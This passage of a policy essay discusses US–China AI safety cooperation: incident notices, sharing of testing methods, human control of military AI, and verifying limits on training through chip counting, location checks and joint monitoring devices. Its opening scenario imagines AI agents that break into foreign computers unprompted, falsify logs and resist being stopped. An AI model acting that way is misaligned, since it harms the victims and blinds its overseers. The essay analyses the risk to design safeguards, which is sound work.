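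| Final account | Developer's government | 30 days | General cause and what the developer has changed |

The first notice could be as short as this:

> An AI system under test in the United States has been entering computers in Hangzhou without authorisation since about 02:00 Beijing time on 11 July. As far as its developer knows, nobody instructed it to do so. The developer has stopped most of the agents but not all. Please block the attached addresses and preserve your records.

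The attached records matter because agents that falsify logs can mislead the victim about the attack. The developer's data centre may have its own record of outgoing traffic, which the agents would find harder to alter if they had no access to the recording equipment.

The notice doesn't need to include the model's weights, the developer's instructions to it or the type of chip it runs on. Deciding what to include is harder if the agents used an unpatched flaw in common software. The Chinese company needs to know about the flaw to protect itself, but Chinese hackers could use a full description to attack American companies. Washington could describe a temporary defence in the notice, such as switching off the affected function, and give the details to the software's maker first.

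### Why companies must report to their government first

The developer has nearly all the facts about an AI incident, and without them a US official could not answer Beijing's questions. Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* also cite the lack of private-sector involvement as one reason to doubt that the alert system will work.

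A company could in theory call Beijing directly, but Chinese officials would not know whether Washington endorsed its account, and the company's lawyers would have strong reasons to delay the call. A government can also compare reports from several developers and notice that two apparently separate accidents have the same cause.

Existing reporting rules don't fit this purpose well. California's 2025 law gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to a state emergency office. China requires many network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, but the rule is aimed mainly at operators whose own networks are affected. In the Hangzhou case, Beijing would probably hear from the victim quickly, while Washington might not hear from the developer until the crisis was over.

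Duty officers should be able to send routine notices on their own authority. Sisson makes an exception for notices about nuclear command systems and similarly critical infrastructure, which she thinks should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

Each notice would embarrass the sender and show the other side something about what the sender's agents can do. Triolo thinks whether the channel lasts will depend on how the governments protect sensitive information. The chip controls also make companies with smuggled or unlicensed chips afraid to report. Both governments could reduce this fear by promising not to use a notice as evidence in an export-control case. American prosecutors could still pursue the company with evidence from elsewhere. Washington might be unwilling to make even this limited promise during a smuggling scandal, but without it, companies with such chips would be the least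 likely to report.

Compliance is fairly easy to check when an AI agent enters the other country's systems, because the victim has its own evidence. Once a year, technical staff could compare the intrusions each side had traced to the other's AI systems with the notices it had received, much as the American and Soviet navies reviewed their incidents at sea. They could also practise with invented incidents. Neither method would reveal an accident that stayed inside one country's laboratory.

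### Comparing tests before release

The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects could cover which dangers developers test for, at what stage they test, who sees the results and how many attempts a model gets. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 2 per cent of its attempts. A developer that tries once will probably conclude that the model can't do it. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of seeing at least one success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. Requiring developers to make at least 100 attempts would therefore make tests much more informative, and a rival would learn nothing from the rule about how to carry out the task.

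The methods that get the best performance out of a model are more sensitive. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This instruction greatly improved results on many tasks, and some developers have since built it into their products. So a method that testers invent to expose a danger can also improve the rival's models. Testing whether a model can help with weapons is riskier still, because the questions themselves can contain secrets.

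Joint tests of each other's models would be hard to arrange, because a Chinese team that questioned an American model at length could use its answers to copy it through distillation. Washington has already accused Chinese firms of such copying, so it is unlikely to give Chinese testers access to a model like Mythos, and each side will have to test its own models.

A leading country has shared safety knowledge before without sharing the dangerous technology itself. In the early 1960s, Bucknall and colleagues write, the United States explained the basic design of its Permissive Action Links to the Soviet Union. These devices prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation, and the early ones were simple enough to describe without revealing how the weapon worked. A rival's accident can hurt the leading country too, which Trump did not account for when he said that a leader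 doesn't "open it up".

The chip controls don't prevent an exchange of written methods, but they make a shared research data centre impractical, since American chips for a site in China would need licences. They may also make it harder for Chinese developers to follow an agreed method, because running a long test 100 times takes computing power they could use to serve customers.

Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so American officials can run the developers' tests themselves and compare the results with what was reported. Chinese officials can't do the same with closed American models. A fairer start would be for both governments to run the same harmless test on the same published model. If their results differed, the engineers would learn which side's method had missed something, without either side revealing a secret.

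### What human involvement would have to mean

TechRadar notes that, since the Shenzhen meeting, neither government has explained what counts as a major military action, how much human participation is enough, or how anyone would monitor compliance.

Suppose an AI system proposes 200 bombing targets in an hour and one officer approves them all. A human was involved in every decision, but he had an average of 18 seconds for each. To tell this apart from real control, an agreement would have to answer several questions:

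- Which decisions does it cover? It might list the launch of any nuclear weapon, the start of an attack on another country's territory and the choice of each target outside an agreed exception for defence against incoming missiles.
- Who decides? The rule should require a named officer with the authority to refuse.
- What does the officer see? He needs some evidence besides the machine's recommendation, such as the original image of the target.
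- How long does he have? A minimum time would rule out approval in bulk.
- What happens if he does nothing? The system must hold fire, because otherwise his silence counts as consent.
- What record remains? The log should show the recommendation, the evidence, the decision and the times.

An outsider could check the first five answers against both armed forces' rules, if they were published, and could watch a demonstration at an exercise. Neither the rules nor the demonstration would show what happens in a war. The records would be better evidence, but no army will routinely let a rival read them.

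As a partial solution, each army could give the other a digital fingerprint of its log every day, which is a short number calculated from the whole log. The number reveals nothing useful about the contents, but any later change to the log would produce a different one. After a disputed strike, an army could show the relevant log and prove that nobody had rewritten it since the day it shared the fingerprint. It could still have made false entries at the time, or refuse to show the log.

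Both sides would also worry about revealing how quickly they can act. If an enemy knows that an officer must take at least 60 seconds over each decision, it can plan an attack that leaves the officer only 40 seconds to decide. The armed forces will therefore resist detailed rules for defence more strongly than rules for starting an attack.

Chip controls matter little to an agreement on narrow military uses of AI, either as an obstacle or as a means of checking compliance. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that small AI systems may be enough for such uses. Software that picks targets can run on a few chips inside a vehicle, which a count of data-centre chips would miss.

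For now, the talks could probably achieve at most a common written text on this subject that lists the decisions it covers, plus briefings on each side's rules. In his November speech, Bessent also spoke of exchanging practices for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times. That phrase is stronger than "involved" and would be a better starting point for a text.

### Why limits on development lead back to chips

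A limit on development might forbid training a model above a certain size until it has passed agreed tests. Countries would be much more tempted to break this limit than to withhold an incident notice, because a country that secretly kept training could gain a lead. Each government would want proof that the other had stopped.

Neither government can confirm that the other is keeping to an agreement on AI training by looking at a data centre from outside. Shavit (2023) explains in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that training a useful model and training a dangerous one take the same hardware, and only the code and data differ. Code and data are easy to copy and hide, but a large training run needs thousands of physical chips for months.

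The October draft of China's export list sets a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations for a model. An H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second at full speed, and developers typically get perhaps 40 per cent of that in training. A training run at that threshold would therefore use more than 30,000 H200s for three months, and that many chips are hard to hide if somebody has counted them from the start.

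Shavit proposes three kinds of checks. First, software built into each chip would occasionally save a copy of the model weights held in the chip's memory, as a trace of what the chip was doing. Second, the developer would record the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would then rerun parts of the training to check that this record leads to the saved weights, using methods that keep the model and data secret. Third, chip-producing countries would track each chip so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

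Inspectors could detect a forbidden run by examining a random sample of a country's chips. If the run used a share *f* of the chips and inspectors examined *n*, their chance of finding at least one that was used would be about 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If a country declared 100,000 chips and secretly used 2,000 of them (*f* = 0.02), examining 150 would give about a 95 per cent chance of detection. But if the 2,000 chips were never declared, examining the declared ones would not find them, so a complete count of the country's chips matters more than the inspections.

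Baker and colleagues accordingly divide the problem into what a country declares and what it hides. Inspectors have to confirm that declared models came from the training the developer describes and have the required properties. They also have to confirm that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that no hidden ones exist. A cheat will choose whichever of these checks is weakest. The paper describes six largely separate ways to cover all of them:

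| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep traces of their work for confidential analysis | Depends on trusting the chip's maker |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have approved record the data chips exchange | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether the declared work adds up | Unsolved technical problems |
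| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many staff know, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for contradictions between staff accounts | Staff may lie well |
| Intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages | Hard to prove to anyone else |

The methods that rely on people could start with little preparation. But a Chinese engineer who reported a violation to American inspectors might face trial for espionage, so whistleblowers would probably be a weaker safeguard in China than in the United States. According to the paper, the technical methods will probably remain open to cheating until researchers make substantial progress.

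Later proposals try to use simpler tools. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests joint monitoring of the gates through which chips enter and leave a data centre, as American and Soviet inspectors did at missile factories. It rates this as feasible in under two years, since existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could monitor them. It expresses more doubt about estimates based on energy use, which become difficult when a data centre mixes old and new chips.

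*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban large-scale training but let companies keep running existing models. It would do this partly by limiting how quickly chips can exchange data, because chips training a large model together must exchange data constantly, while chips answering users' questions need to exchange much less. This distinction has become less clear because developers now train models partly by having them attempt millions of tasks and rewarding the successes, and much of that work looks like ordinary use.

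All these schemes would apply to both countries. Chinese inspectors would need access to American data centres, or at least to devices inside them, so Washington might be the first to refuse.

### How the controls help and hinder counting

Inspectors could count almost every advanced AI chip made outside China before it reached a customer, because only a few factories would need inspecting. TSMC manufactures most of the world's leading AI chips, and three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory those chips need.

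The conditions on the H200 already require some of this work, since sellers must send the chips through the United States for testing and name certain remote users. But a name on a licence doesn't prove where a chip ends up. *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the address given by one approved buyer, New Matrix, was an empty office.

The same controls make chips harder to count, because smugglers and their customers have every reason to hide them. In October an Israeli security firm, Lava, detected 32 banned Blackwell-generation chips on the network of state-owned China Telecom but could not say where they physically were, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Nvidia replied that smuggling is a "drop in the bucket". Thirty-two chips don't disprove that, but the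 case shows that outsiders can learn little even about chips they have found.

Bans on foreign chips also help Chinese chipmakers find customers, and outsiders have no count of the chips those companies make. If Huawei meets its reported plan to make 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026 and American estimates are off by 20 per cent, the error would be 120,000 chips. Together, those chips would be about as fast as 90,000 H200s, nearly three times as many as the forbidden run needs. Before the controls, most of China's advanced AI chips came from Nvidia, so counting Nvidia's chips would have covered most of the country's computing power.

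Controls on manufacturing tools and memory, by contrast, keep Chinese chip output low and confined to a few factories, so inspectors would have less to count if Beijing ever let them in. Someone who cared only about verification might restrict the tools and sell China registered chips, but those chips would immediately strengthen Chinese AI and probably wouldn't stop China from building its own chips.

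Verification could eventually replace some export controls. Shavit suggests that the two governments might prevent or reverse some restrictions if they agreed on permitted uses of restricted chips and could check them. Baker and colleagues make a similar case for checking how exported chips are used instead of banning sales to whole countries. This would give Beijing a reason to accept inspectors and Washington something in return for relaxing the rules. Neither government would want to move first while the verification methods remain unproven.

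### Location checks and the fear of hidden features

American lawmakers want a simpler check that shows only where a chip is. The Chip Security Act would accept inspections, sworn statements or a signal from the chip, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). A research centre at Georgetown University concluded in September that the signal was the cheapest option.

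Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains how a chip's location can be checked. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which sends back proof of its identity, and the server measures the round-trip time. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply reaches a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds by cable.

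A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is not in China, but a slow one may only mean that the network is busy, and a chip that is offline doesn't reply at all. The method is also too imprecise for an arms-control agreement. One millisecond of uncertainty in the round-trip time corresponds to about 100 kilometres, so the method couldn't distinguish a declared data centre from a secret one in the next town. It also couldn't show what either was training.

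The chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable, but Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this, Infobae reports, but it already has a tool of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence. The software estimates a chip's location from delays in communication with Nvidia's own servers, as TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described before the software was released.

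Nvidia will require some foreign cloud companies to use the tool and plans to check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, a small share of the "tens of millions" that Nvidia says are in service in approved countries. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who don't comply.

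Beijing sees such features as a way for Washington to gain remote access to Chinese data centres. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20 chip. It cited American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking and claimed that American experts had revealed mature technology for locating Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely, according to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025). Nvidia denies that its chips contain back doors. The regulator offered no technical evidence in its statement, and the accusation also suited the Chinese government, which wanted companies to buy Chinese chips.

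The suspicion is still a reasonable worry about the future. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* reports that the tool will supply information for audits by BIS. The Chip Security Act would only require chips to be locatable, but Foster plans to propose next year that an advanced processor must verify a licence before it connects. Whoever issued the licences could then stop a chip from working by withholding its licence. If Washington adopted that rule for exports, China would have good reason to reject any monitoring built into American chips, including monitoring for a safety agreement.

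An agreement would therefore need equipment that neither country controls. The two countries could approve the design of a separate device attached to the chips, publish its software and pay outsiders to look for hidden weaknesses, as Bucknall and colleagues suggest for jointly developed tools. The device would report only the facts both countries had agreed to share. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others photograph their territory from the air with certified cameras of limited resolution.

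American and Soviet scientists did this kind of work before their governments had settled how to verify a treaty. The two countries signed a limit on the size of underground nuclear tests in 1974 but disagreed for years about how to measure them. In 1988 each side's scientists measured an explosion at the other's test site in a Joint Verification Experiment, and the treaty came into force in 1990. An AI version could begin with a few dozen older chips in each country. Engineers from both sides would attach the same device to the chips, run an agreed training job, and then try to make the device give a false reading. China already has suitable chips, so Washington would not have to relax its limits on chip sales. American participants might still need an export licence to discuss some technical details.
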